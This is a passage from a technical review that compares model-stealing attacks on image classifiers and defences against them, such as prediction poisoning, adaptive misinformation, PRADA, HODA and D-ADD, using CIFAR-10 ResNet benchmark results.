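| Ensemble, label disagreement | 82.93% | 47.86% | 64.75% | 33.32% |
| The same, with pseudo-labels | 83.06% | 49.90% | 62.57% | 30.79% |
| Ensemble, consensus entropy with k-center | 81.59% | 49.68% | 68.21% | 45.85% |

Pseudo-labels made little difference on CIFAR-10, adding 0.6 points with one selection rule and 0.1 with the other. One reason may be that Jindal and colleagues allowed at most 100 pseudo-labelled images per class, or 1,000 in total, compared with 27,000 labelled by the target. On Caltech256, pseudo-labels lowered the result by about two points with either rule. Jindal and colleagues attribute this to uneven classes. They argue that the ensemble is confident mainly about classes it has already seen often, so the extra images reinforce those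 classes and the networks forget the others.

Adding the k-center rule, which favours varied queries, raised accuracy by 5.5 points on Caltech256 and 7.0 on CUBS200 but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-10. Variety probably matters more when the attacker must find examples of 200 classes rather than ten.

Switching to the ensemble gave the largest gain on CIFAR-10, six to seven points. But this step changed both the networks and the choice of queries, and no version combines the ensemble with random queries. The results for individual networks help to separate the two effects. The ensemble's ResNet-34 reached at most 74.21% on CIFAR-10, slightly less than the 75.64% from random queries. It beat the random baseline by less than one point on CIFAR-100 and Caltech256, and by 2.5 points on CUBS200. Careful selection therefore made little difference on CIFAR-10, at least for this architecture, and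 the gain there seems to have come from adding other networks.

### An accurate copy that is not a close one

One of those networks did better alone than the whole ensemble. The table shows the best results for each on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how often adversarial examples crafted on that network also fooled the target.

| Substitute | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Agreement with target | Adversarial examples that transfer |
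|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 56.5% | 63.93% | 64.31% | 59.66% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 73.3% | 74.21% | 75.33% | 97.64% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 million | 74.4% | 80.55% | 81.30% | 71.64% |
| MobileNetV3 | 5.5 million | 75.3% | 79.53% | 80.62% | 52.41% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 9.1 million | 80.6% | 87.61% | 87.12% | 54.81% |

EfficientNet-B2 was 4.5 points more accurate than the best ensemble. In a majority vote, AlexNet's vote counts as much as EfficientNet's, so the weaker networks can outvote the best one. An attacker who only wanted accuracy on this task could have trained EfficientNet without the other four networks.

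These results also help to explain what Orekondy and colleagues meant by complexity. The network with the most parameters made the worst copy, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose almost in step with accuracy on ImageNet. The relationship is weaker on CUBS200, where DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B2 and ResNet-34 all scored between 36% and 37%. A strong pretrained network seems to help most when its pretraining covered much of the target's task, as ImageNet does for CIFAR-10.

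It is therefore unclear how much EfficientNet learned from the target. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech256, it was the only one of the five whose accuracy was higher than its agreement with the target. The other four matched the target's predictions more often than the true labels, as one would expect of a copy. EfficientNet's adversarial examples also transferred poorly, although it had the highest agreement of the five. Jindal and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet and MobileNet do the task well but are not valid copies, because their decision boundaries differ from the target's.

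The ResNet-34 substitute was 13 points less accurate than EfficientNet, yet 97.64% of its adversarial examples transferred. An attacker who wants to fool the target would therefore do better with the matching architecture, which is the opposite of the advice for one who wants a free classifier. It is unclear how much of this success comes from copying, because two ResNet-34s may share weaknesses even if neither has learned from the other. Jindal and colleagues did not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the target's answers by testing a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10's true labels without any queries.

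## How defences change the results

Most of the results so far come from targets that return their real predictions to everyone. An owner who wants to prevent copying can instead alter the returned probabilities or watch for customers whose queries look like an attack. Researchers often use Knockoff Nets to test both kinds of defence. Both will sometimes mislead paying customers as well as copiers.

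### Prediction poisoning

The mildest alteration keeps the top class and distorts the other probabilities. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, found that this offers little protection because the attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the top class alone. When their CIFAR-10 target returned only the top class, the Knockoff Nets copy lost 0.2 points of accuracy, far less than in the studies described earlier. The largest loss was 23.4 points, on the bird classifier.

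Their own defence can therefore change the top class. It aims to spoil the gradient, the direction in which each answer pushes the substitute's weights during training. Let $G$ be a matrix whose row $k$ holds the derivatives of $\log q_k(x)$, the substitute's log-probability for class $k$, with respect to each weight. An answer $y$ then pushes the weights in the direction $G^T y$. The owner returns a different set of probabilities $\tilde y$, chosen to solve

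$$\max_{\tilde y}\; \left\lVert \frac{G^T \tilde y}{\lVert G^T \tilde y\rVert_2} - \frac{G^T y}{\lVert G^T y\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde y - y \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon.$$

Both vectors have length 1 after the division, so the objective equals $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true push and the false one. The total change in the probabilities is at most $\varepsilon$, which can be anything from 0 to 2.

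The owner cannot see the attacker's weights, so the defence computes $G$ on a stand-in network with random weights. It tries putting all the probability on each class in turn, picks the class that turns the gradient furthest, and moves $y$ towards it as far as $\varepsilon$ allows. Suppose the model's original output is 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.05 for ship, and ship turns the gradient furthest. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the service returns 0.66, 0.04 and 0.30, and the customer still gets "cat". With $\varepsilon = 1$ it returns 0.43, 0.02 and 0.55, and the customer gets "ship". When the top class has a narrower lead, the label can change at a smaller $\varepsilon$, so customers with borderline images are affected first.

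Even a large change leaves the attacker with a usable training signal. In a CIFAR-10 test where Orekondy and colleagues gave the defence the exact weights of the attacker's model, $\varepsilon = 1$ turned the gradient by an average of 24.9°. The cosine of that angle is 0.91, so training still moves mostly in the right direction, but more slowly.

The defence reduced the accuracy of copies made with 50,000 queries. On the bird classifier, the Knockoff Nets copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, while the target's fell by 2 points. On MNIST, the copy's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target's fell by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, where the target was a VGG16 rather than a ResNet, the defence still lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 points when the attacker used only the top class. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the class-by-class search with a provably optimal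 algorithm, which disturbs the gradient more.

### Adaptive misinformation

Prediction poisoning distorts the answers to everyone's queries. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed misleading only those who send unfamiliar images. They noticed that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was usually less confident about CIFAR-100 images than about CIFAR-10 test images. They widened this gap by also training the target to give all classes equal probability on a set of outlier images, which for CIFAR-10 came from ImageNet.

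The defence needs a second network, which the owner trains to give the correct class a low probability. Write $p(x)$ for the target's real probabilities, $p_{(1)}(x)$ for the highest of them, and $m(x)$ for the second network's probabilities. The service returns

$$p'(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \alpha\, m(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\nu\,(p_{(1)}(x) - \tau)}}.$$

The owner sets the threshold $\tau$, and $\nu$ controls how sharply the answer changes around it. Here are two made-up images with $\tau = 0.7$ and the value of $\nu$ that Kariyappa and Qureshi used, 1,000:

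| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat: real answer | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Second network | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| **Returned** ($\alpha = 1/(1+e^{260}) \approx 0$) | **0.96** | **0.03** | **0.01** |
| Photograph of a fox: real answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second network | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| **Returned** ($\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-200}) \approx 1$) | **0.05** | **0.15** | **0.80** |

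The formula is nearly a switch, since $\alpha$ falls from 0.5 at the threshold to below 0.01 when the top probability is just 0.005 higher. A customer's blurred picture of a cat, with a top probability of 0.65, would get the same treatment as the fox. Raising $\tau$ misleads the copier more often, but also misleads more such customers. (Kariyappa and Qureshi write that lowering it has this effect, which contradicts their own formula.)

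"Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation" reports that its defence lowered copies' accuracy by up to 40 points and the target's by less than half a point. It also reports that the defence worked better than prediction poisoning on every dataset. On Flowers-17, a set of 17 flower species, the Knockoff Nets copy reached 14.3% accuracy with adaptive misinformation and 63.6% with prediction poisoning. Both defences reduced the target's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91% in this comparison, which therefore assumes an owner willing to accept a loss of about seven points.

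### Who loses more, the owner or the copier

*Black-Box Dissector* tested both defences on one target, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, using 30,000 ImageNet queries and hard labels. Its attack combines guided erasing with self-distillation, in which the substitute also learns from its own averaged predictions. The number after each defence is the threshold $\tau$ for adaptive misinformation or the limit $\varepsilon$ for prediction poisoning.

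| Defence | Target | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief, k-center | ActiveThief, entropy | Black-Box Dissector | Dissector without self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 74.44% | 74.24% | 74.21% | 80.47% | 79.02% |
| Misinformation, 0.5 | 91.23% | 74.13% | 69.14% | 71.61% | 79.95% | 78.66% |
| Misinformation, 0.7 | 89.10% | 73.61% | 59.78% | 64.84% | 78.25% | 73.61% |
| Misinformation, 0.9 | 85.14% | 54.98% | 50.19% | 51.07% | 74.40% | 61.81% |
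| Poisoning, 0.5 | 91.56% | 71.83% | 73.75% | 72.07% | 80.01% | 78.87% |
| Poisoning, 0.8 | 89.45% | 58.01% | 60.89% | 65.83% | 79.23% | 76.49% |

The strongest misinformation setting lowered the Knockoff Nets copy's accuracy by 19.5 percentage points and the target's by 6.4. The share of wrong answers the owner's customers received rose from 8.4% to 14.9%, an increase of about three-quarters. Few businesses would accept this to hinder copying that may not be happening.

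The defence barely helped the owner against Black-Box Dissector. At the same setting, the attack's copy lost 6.1 points, slightly less than the target did, so its relative accuracy stayed at about 0.87×. Much of this resilience comes from self-distillation, which added 1.5 points without a defence and 12.6 under the strongest misinformation. Wang and colleagues explain that both defences work by putting wrong labels into the transfer set, and that self-distillation stops the substitute from fitting those labels too closely.

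Poisoning at 0.8 seems to offer a much better trade-off against Knockoff Nets than misinformation at 0.7. The copy lost 16.4 points and the target 2.1 under poisoning, compared with 0.8 and 2.5 under misinformation. But the misinformation result depends on a figure of 73.61%, which appears twice in the same row and may be a copying error. The results for ActiveThief show no such difference. Its k-center copy lost 14.5 points under misinformation and 13.4 under poisoning, with similar target losses under each, and its entropy copy lost 9.4 and 8.4. On this evidence the two defences are about equally good, whereas Kariyappa and Qureshi found a clear advantage for their own, possibly because their targets had been trained to give low confidence on outliers, which makes surrogate images easier to detect with a threshold.

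### A filter for single images

If the owner could reliably tell surrogate images from customers' images, they would not have to change the answers customers receive. Atli and colleagues built a filter that classifies every incoming image as belonging to the target's task or not. They froze the layers of a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on the target's training images and 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested the filter with other ImageNet photographs as the attacker's queries and the target's test images as the customers' queries.

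| Target | Attacker's images flagged | Customers' images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic5 | 99% | 99% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 93% | 93% |
| Caltech256 | 63% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10, a simple threshold on the target's top probability caught only 28% of the attacker's images when it accepted the same share of customers' images. The filter did just as well on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages queries as with ImageNet queries, which suggests that training it on ImageNet gave it no unfair advantage. The filter failed on Caltech256 because that task covers everyday objects, which the pools also contain.

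The CIFAR-10 result may overstate how well the filter works. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and Atli and colleagues enlarged them for their pretrained networks, which blurred the images. The filter may have partly learned to separate blurred pictures from sharp ones, in which case it would flag a customer's sharp photograph of a dog as an attack.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with an acceptance rate of 96% can flag more images from ordinary customers than from attackers. If one query in 100 comes from an attacker, then out of 10,000 queries the filter correctly flags 96 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 396 of the 9,900 legitimate queries. About four out of five flagged images would belong to ordinary customers. An owner can reduce such errors by judging many queries from the same account together.

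### PRADA's distance test

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of this kind in *PRADA*. It uses only the distances between images, not what the images show. The owner compares each new image with earlier images from the same customer that the target put in the same class, and records the distance to the nearest one. To save memory, the owner leaves out of the comparison set any image that was very close to one already in it. Juuti and colleagues expect an ordinary customer's distances to follow a bell curve, as the distances between random points nearly do.

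The attack of Papernot and colleagues produces a different pattern because it makes new images by moving every pixel of an old one by a fixed step $\lambda$. For an image with $d$ pixel values, the new image lies at a distance of

$$\sqrt{d\,\lambda^2} = \lambda\sqrt{d}$$

from the old one, unless some pixels reach pure black or white. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the distance is 2.8 every time, and the recorded distances pile up in a spike.

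After 100 queries, PRADA begins to measure how well the distances fit a bell curve. It discards any distance more than three standard deviations from the mean, sorts the rest as $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W = \frac{\big(a_1 x_{(1)} + \dots + a_n x_{(n)}\big)^2}{(x_1 - \bar x)^2 + \dots + (x_n - \bar x)^2},$$

where the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected of a true bell curve. $W$ is close to 1 for a good fit, and the owner raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. On MNIST, PRADA detected Papernot's attack after 120 queries, only 20 after the synthetic images began, without any false alarms.

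The right threshold depends on how customers behave. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches, producing very similar pictures. A threshold strict enough to catch one of the attacks on the traffic-sign classifier also caused many false alarms for the car.

PRADA is of little use against Knockoff Nets. Randomly sampled CIFAR-100 photographs are not separated by fixed steps, and the distances between them look much like those between randomly sampled CIFAR-10 photographs. The photographs are wrong for the target's task, but PRADA doesn't check for that. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested PRADA on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 500 queries per user. It detected 96.7% and 94.2% of the users who sent two kinds of synthetic image, but only 4.4% of those who sent CIFAR-100 photographs and 1.6% of those who sent TinyImageNet photographs.

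### HODA's hardness histogram

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' detector, HODA, compares queries with what the target has learned. The owner keeps snapshots of the target from several stages of training, numbered in order from 0. The *hardness* of an image is the number of the first snapshot from which the predicted class no longer changes. If five snapshots all predict "frog", the hardness is 0. If they predict "deer", "dog", "dog", "dog" and "dog", it is 1, and if they predict "cat", "deer", "dog", "cat" and "dog", it is 4.

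Most CIFAR-10 test images are easy for a CIFAR-10 target, which settles on their class early. Few surrogate images are, whether synthetic or natural, because they lie far from anything in the training set. HODA therefore counts how many of a user's images fall at each level of hardness and compares this histogram $H_u$ with the usual one, $H_n$, through the Pearson distance,

$$PD(H_n, H_u) = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(H_n, H_u)}{\sigma_{H_n}\,\sigma_{H_u}},$$

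where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. A made-up example with five snapshots:

| Hardness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Distance from usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual histogram | 70% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 5% | |
| Customer | 64% | 14% | 9% | 6% | 7% | 0.003 |
| Copier | 25% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 22% | 0.311 |

For 100 queries to the CIFAR-10 target, the five-snapshot version had a threshold of 0.044, so it would flag the copier but not the customer. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set this threshold without attack data, using the largest distance they found among 40,000 random samples of normal images.

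With 11 snapshots and 100 queries per user, HODA detected every simulated attack on the CIFAR-10 target, including both Knockoff Nets pools, and wrongly flagged 0.02% of benign users. With five snapshots, it detected about 94% of the Knockoff Nets users. Natural surrogate images, which are hard to flag by their distances from one another, can therefore be flagged by their relation to the target's training. The main drawback for the owner is the extra computing, because every query must go through five or 11 networks instead of one.

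These benign users all sent CIFAR-10 test images, which makes them easy to recognise. Detection becomes harder when a larger share of the attacker's queries resembles the target's own data. Tests that use an account's query history, including PRADA and HODA, are also weaker if one attacker uses many accounts. Atli and colleagues' filter avoids this weakness because it checks each image separately.

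### D-ADD

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, combined account-level detection with a much harsher response. For each account, the defence keeps the target's internal features for the most recent queries, 16 of them in the CIFAR-10 test. It groups these by predicted class and compares each group with the training images of that class. If $\mu^r_c$ and $\Sigma^r_c$ are the mean and covariance of the training features for class $c$, and $\mu^a_c$ and $\Sigma^a_c$ those of the account's recent queries, the difference is

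$$d_c = \lVert \mu^r_c - \mu^a_c \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big[\Sigma^r_c + \Sigma^a_c - 2\big(\Sigma^r_c \Sigma^a_c\big)^{1/2}\Big].$$

The first term measures how far the average query is from the average training image, and the second compares how the two groups spread around their averages. The account's score is the average of $d_c$ over the classes, weighted by the number of recent queries in each. Before computing the score, the defence moves each query's features partway towards the class averages, which helps customers whose pictures differ somewhat from the training set. If the score is still above a threshold, the service returns a random label.

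Mei and colleagues compared D-ADD with adaptive misinformation and two other defences, EDM and CIP. EDM uses several models trained to disagree about unfamiliar images, and CIP trains the target with examples of attack queries. The targets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were 16-layer wide residual networks, and the Flowers-17 target was a ResNet-18. All returned soft labels. The last five columns give the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy.

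| Target | Pool | Target accuracy | No defence | Misinformation | EDM | CIP | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.27% | 87.11% | 77.2% | 68.50% | 75.59% | 12.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.53% | 49.31% | 51.0% | 41.16% | 32.77% | 3.15% |
| Flowers-17 | Indoor67 | 88.75% | 82.35% | 27.2% | 30.15% | 12.93% | 6.88% |

With D-ADD, all three copies had accuracy close to chance. This result depends on how well the detector works, because a copier who receives almost nothing but random labels has little to learn from. With a threshold set to accept 95% of customers' queries, represented by CIFAR-10 test images, the detector accepted 0.03% of the copier's CIFAR-100 queries. A threshold on the top probability accepted 34.46%, and PRADA accepted 95.52%.

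The measured loss of accuracy was small. The CIFAR-10 target lost none, and the CIFAR-100 target fell from 74.53% to 74.16%. The paper's text puts the worst loss below 0.1%, which does not match this figure. However, these losses were measured on each dataset's own test images. When Mei and colleagues used STL-10 photographs of the same classes to represent customers' queries, a threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted 5.69% of the CIFAR-100 queries. That is still good detection, but one in 20 ordinary queries would get a random answer, which is worse for a customer than a slightly distorted one.

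The STL-10 test also points to a limit that better detectors cannot remove. The defence has to accept STL-10 photographs because real customers send similar pictures, but Oliynyk and colleagues found with CINIC-10 that such pictures also make excellent queries for a copier. Atli and colleagues consider this limit inherent to any detector of unfamiliar images. D-ADD's authors state that its results apply to attackers who lack pictures like those customers send.

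### Defences since D-ADD

*RADEP* (2025) also tested its defence against Knockoff Nets, using a ResNet-18 target trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the pool of query images. The copy had the same architecture as the target, which favours the attacker. *MISLEADER* (2025) reports that its defence, an ensemble of distilled models, reduced the Knockoff Nets copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.39% to 54.85%. The copy reached 68.50% against EDM alone, and 59.18% and 60.21% when EDM was combined with each of two other defences.

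Mei and colleagues report the same 68.50% for EDM, and their EDM figures for MNIST and CIFAR-100 also match, although the undefended copies in the two papers differ. The EDM results therefore probably come from an earlier experiment, and MISLEADER's 13.65-point lead over EDM may partly reflect a different set-up. The copy made against MISLEADER is also far more accurate than the 12.42% reported for D-ADD, but the undefended copies in those two tests differ, and D-ADD can return random labels to a whole account.

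Some owners may prefer to leave the model's answers unchanged and prove the theft afterwards. RADEP adds watermarks and backdoor triggers, which are planted behaviours that the owner can later look for in a suspected copy. *CREDIT* (2026) verifies ownership with a mathematical guarantee, and its tests include copies made with Knockoff Nets' random queries. Atli and colleagues had recommended more work on ownership verification because it can discourage copying even when the attacker's queries look like a customer's. However, it only helps owners who can examine the suspected copy.

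## Which attacks reported CIFAR-10 results against ResNet targets

Of the surrogate-data attacks described so far, only Black-Box Dissector, Marich, Army of Thieves and SwiftThief have substantial CIFAR-10 results against a ResNet target in their original papers. Knockoff Nets has only the small test in its supplement. Its other CIFAR-10 results, and every ActiveThief result against a ResNet, come from later studies that used the attacks as baselines or to test defences.

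The table lists results for undefended targets. Where this is clear, "random" or "pretrained" after a network means it started from random or ImageNet weights, respectively. Blank cells mark missing numbers.

| Attack, study and year | Target | Target accuracy | Substitute | Pool | Labels | Queries | Accuracy | Agreement | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets, Orekondy and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-18, random | | ResNet-18, random | | soft | 50,000 | 46.5% | | |
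| The same | ResNet-18, random | | ResNet-18, pretrained | | soft | 50,000 | 78.9% | | |
| Knockoff Nets, Atli and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 94.6% | ResNet-34, pretrained | ImageNet | soft | 100,000 | 88.2% | | 0.93× |
| The same | ResNet-34, pretrained | 94.6% | VGG-16, pretrained | ImageNet | soft | 100,000 | 82.9% | | 0.88× |
| The same, repeated | ResNet-34, pretrained | 94.6% | ResNet-34, pretrained | ImageNet | soft | | 71.1% | | 0.75× |
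| The same, repeated | ResNet-34, pretrained | 94.6% | ResNet-34, pretrained | ImageNet | hard | | 53.6% | | 0.57× |
| Knockoff Nets, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-20 | 92.26% | 22-layer wide ResNet, random | CIFAR-100 | soft | 50,000 | 82.56% | | 0.89× |
| Knockoff Nets, *Black-Box Dissector*, 2021 | ResNet-34 | 91.56% | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | hard | 30,000 | 74.44% | 75.32% | 0.81× |
| ActiveThief (DFAL), same study | ResNet-34 | 91.56% | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | hard | 30,000 | 75.62% | 76.72% | 0.83× |
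| Black-Box Dissector, same study | ResNet-34 | 91.56% | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | hard | 30,000 | 80.47% | 82.14% | 0.88× |
| Knockoff Nets, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-18, random | 94.36% | ResNet-18, random | CIFAR-100 | soft | 50,000 | 79.86% | 81.36% | 0.85× |
| The same | ResNet-18, random | 94.36% | ResNet-18, random | CIFAR-100 | hard | 50,000 | 66.88% | 67.98% | 0.71× |
| The same | ResNet-18, random | 94.36% | ResNet-18, random | TinyImageNet | soft | 50,000 | 78.86% | 80.18% | 0.84× |
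| The same | ResNet-18, random | 94.36% | ResNet-18, random | TinyImageNet | hard | 50,000 | 71.29% | 72.43% | 0.76× |
| Marich, Karmakar and Basu, 2023 | ResNet | 91.82% | ResNet-18, pretrained | ImageNet | hard | 8,429 | 71.65% | | 0.78× |
| Army of Thieves, Jindal and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-34 | 92.18% | vote of five networks, pretrained | ImageNet | hard | 30,000 | 83.06% | 84.12% | 0.90× |
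| Its best single network | ResNet-34 | 92.18% | EfficientNet-B2, pretrained | ImageNet | hard | 30,000 | 87.61% | 87.12% | 0.95× |
| SwiftThief, Lee and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-18 | 94.46% | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | soft | 30,000 | 79.73% | | 0.84× |
| The same | ResNet-18 | 94.46% | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | hard | 30,000 | 67.70% | | 0.72× |
| Knockoff Nets, same study | ResNet-18 | 94.46% | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | soft | 30,000 | 56.12% | | 0.59× |
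| ActiveThief, same study | ResNet-18 | 94.46% | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | soft | 30,000 | 59.92% | | 0.63× |
| Random queries, *Attackers Can Do Better*, 2025 | ResNet-34, random | 93.61% | ResNet-18, pretrained | CINIC-10 | hard | 45,000 | 89.43% | | 0.96× |
| The same | ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | ResNet-18, pretrained | CINIC-10 | hard | 45,000 | 91.44% | | 0.94× |
| Knockoff Nets, Mei and colleagues, 2025 | 16-layer wide ResNet | 94.27% | | CIFAR-100 | soft | | 87.11% | | 0.92× |

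Relative accuracy can make a copy look closer to its target than it is. The Army of Thieves vote has a relative accuracy of 0.90×, but it got 16.9% of the test images wrong, more than twice its target's 7.8%. The Knockoff Nets copy in *Black-Box Dissector* has a relative accuracy of 0.81× and made three times as many errors as its target.

### Attacks with other targets

Several well-known attacks have CIFAR-10 results but no ResNet target. ActiveThief and InverseNet each attacked a small convolutional network designed by the researchers. In the appendix to their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues also list a custom target for Mosafi and colleagues' composite-image attack and a VGG-13 for *Extracting Cloud-Based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023). That 2023 attack is easy to confuse with the superpixel attack in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* because both papers have a first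 author named Zhao. The superpixel attack has no CIFAR-10 results. SwiftTheft (2024), which attacked a custom network, is a different attack from SwiftThief.

The appendix is a good starting point, but it has some errors and omissions. It lists Indoor67 as a dataset for Atli and colleagues, who used traffic signs instead, and it leaves out their two small targets. For Knockoff Nets, it lists the four main tasks but not the CIFAR-10 test in the supplement. It also omits the baseline runs in defence papers such as HODA.

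A further difficulty is that the appendix lists datasets and architectures separately. If a paper used CIFAR-10 and MNIST with a ResNet-34 and a custom network, the entry does not show which network classified which dataset. The match is certain only when there is a single architecture or when the survey describes the combinations elsewhere. On that basis, at least two more surrogate-data papers attacked ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, so the table above is not exhaustive:

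- *Enhance Model Stealing Attack via Label Refining* (2022) used ResNet-34 for all its targets. It has the same first author and the same four datasets as *Black-Box Dissector*.
- *Holistic Implicit Factor Evaluation of Model Extraction Attacks* (2023) trained 16 target architectures on each of four datasets, including CIFAR-10. Five of the architectures are ResNets.

Two others, *D-DAE* (2023) and *Careful What You Wish For* (2022), used both CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 but may not have combined them.

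Zhang and colleagues attacked many published CIFAR-10 classifiers. The results described earlier are averages over targets with different architectures, so they include no figure for any one ResNet.

### How common this target is

CIFAR-10 is the most popular dataset in this field. Oliynyk and colleagues found it in 38 of the 47 papers they reviewed, followed by MNIST in 21, Fashion-MNIST in 18 and CIFAR-100 in eight. ResNet-34 was the most common named target architecture, used in 20 papers, while AlexNet, LeNet and ResNet-18 were used in nine each. Thirteen papers used custom networks, and six left out at least some information about the target.

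The survey lists 17 combinations of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, six with ResNet-18 and four with ResNet-50. Most of the ResNet-34 work is on data-free attacks, so there are fewer surrogate-data results to compare than these counts might suggest. In ten of the papers whose entries include both CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34, the substitutes were trained on generated images, usually with millions of queries.

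Attacks with real images usually use far fewer queries. Most experiments in the survey used at most 50,000. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest dividing the number of queries by the size of the target's training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this ratio is 0.17 for Marich, 0.6 for a 30,000-query attack, and 2 for the main experiment of Atli and colleagues.

Even 30,000 queries may be more than a real service would allow. The survey cites a study of deployed models in which many could not be queried at all, some allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries, and many had no limit.

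### The 30,000-query protocol

*Black-Box Dissector* and *Army of Thieves* come closest to sharing a benchmark. Both attack a ResNet-34 that was trained on CIFAR-10 and returns only hard labels. The attacker has ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, without their labels, and may use them to query the target 30,000 times. Each altered image that an attack such as Black-Box Dissector sends also counts as a query.

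Both papers also describe training the target for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. The step size starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of 10 every 30 epochs. The targets reached 91.56% accuracy in *Black-Box Dissector* and 92.18% in the experiments of Jindal and colleagues.

The table gives the results, with relative accuracy calculated against the target in the same paper.

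| Attack | Accuracy | Agreement | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In *Black-Box Dissector* (target 91.56%)** | | | |
| ActiveThief, DFAL with k-center | 73.98% | 74.97% | 0.81× |
| ActiveThief, entropy | 74.21% | 75.26% | 0.81× |
| ActiveThief, k-center | 74.24% | 75.71% | 0.81× |
| Knockoff Nets | 74.44% | 75.32% | 0.81× |
| ActiveThief, DFAL | 75.62% | 76.72% | 0.83× |
| Black-Box Dissector with k-center | 79.27% | 80.84% | 0.87× |
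| Black-Box Dissector, random selection | 80.47% | 82.14% | 0.88× |
| **In Army of Thieves (target 92.18%)** | | | |
| Random queries | 75.64% | 76.88% | 0.82× |
| Ensemble, consensus entropy | 81.90% | 82.97% | 0.89× |
| Ensemble, label disagreement | 82.93% | 83.82% | 0.90× |
| The same, with pseudo-labels | 83.06% | 84.12% | 0.90× |

Knockoff Nets and the four versions of ActiveThief scored within 1.7 points of one another. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of images alone, and variation between training runs adds to this, so the results give little reason to prefer any of the five. The random queries of Jindal and colleagues did as well as the best version of ActiveThief, though against a slightly different target.

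Black-Box Dissector's lead of 4.85 points over the best earlier attack is much too large to be chance. Its 80.47% is an average over five runs, while the baselines have a single figure each. *Black-Box Dissector* reports a standard deviation of only 0.02 points for this average, which is two test images out of 10,000. This may be a misprint, since the deviation in agreement is 0.16 points and the deviations in accuracy on the other three datasets are between 0.29 and 0.44. Even a spread of half a point would be too small to explain the lead.

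Army of Thieves is a further 2.6 points ahead, at 83.06 compared with 80.47. Its abstract claims an improvement of "at least 3%" over the basic versions of earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10 this is true only of the relative improvement, which is 3.2%.

### Why Army of Thieves may not be the better attack

Jindal and colleagues seem to have taken the earlier attacks' figures from *Black-Box Dissector* instead of running those attacks against their own target. For two versions of ActiveThief and two of Black-Box Dissector, all 24 accuracy and agreement figures on CIFAR-10, Caltech256 and CUBS200 are identical in the two papers to the second decimal. Independent runs against different targets would not produce identical figures. They acknowledge copying the figures for adversarial examples, but their table of accuracies has no such note.

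The copying itself has little effect on the relative accuracies. Black-Box Dissector's 80.47% is 0.879× its own target's accuracy and 0.873× the other target's. The earlier attacks also used different substitutes and training settings from the new one, which is a more serious problem.

Jindal and colleagues also report results on CIFAR-100, which *Black-Box Dissector* does not, so those figures must come from another run. Black-Box Dissector reached 14.32% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 40.59% for ActiveThief with the entropy rule and 43.0% for random queries. Jindal and colleagues do not explain why an attack that led on the other tasks did so badly on this one. The cause may be a fault in the run or a real weakness of the attack. Either way, it is uncertain what CIFAR-10 result they would have obtained by running the attack themselves.

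The comparison is also between a vote of five networks and a single network. If an attacker could use only a ResNet-34, the results would favour Black-Box Dissector instead. Its ResNet-34 reached 0.88× its target's accuracy, while the one in the ensemble reached at most 74.21%, or 0.81×. An attacker could also use Black-Box Dissector to train an EfficientNet-B2, the ensemble's most accurate member, but neither paper tests this combination.

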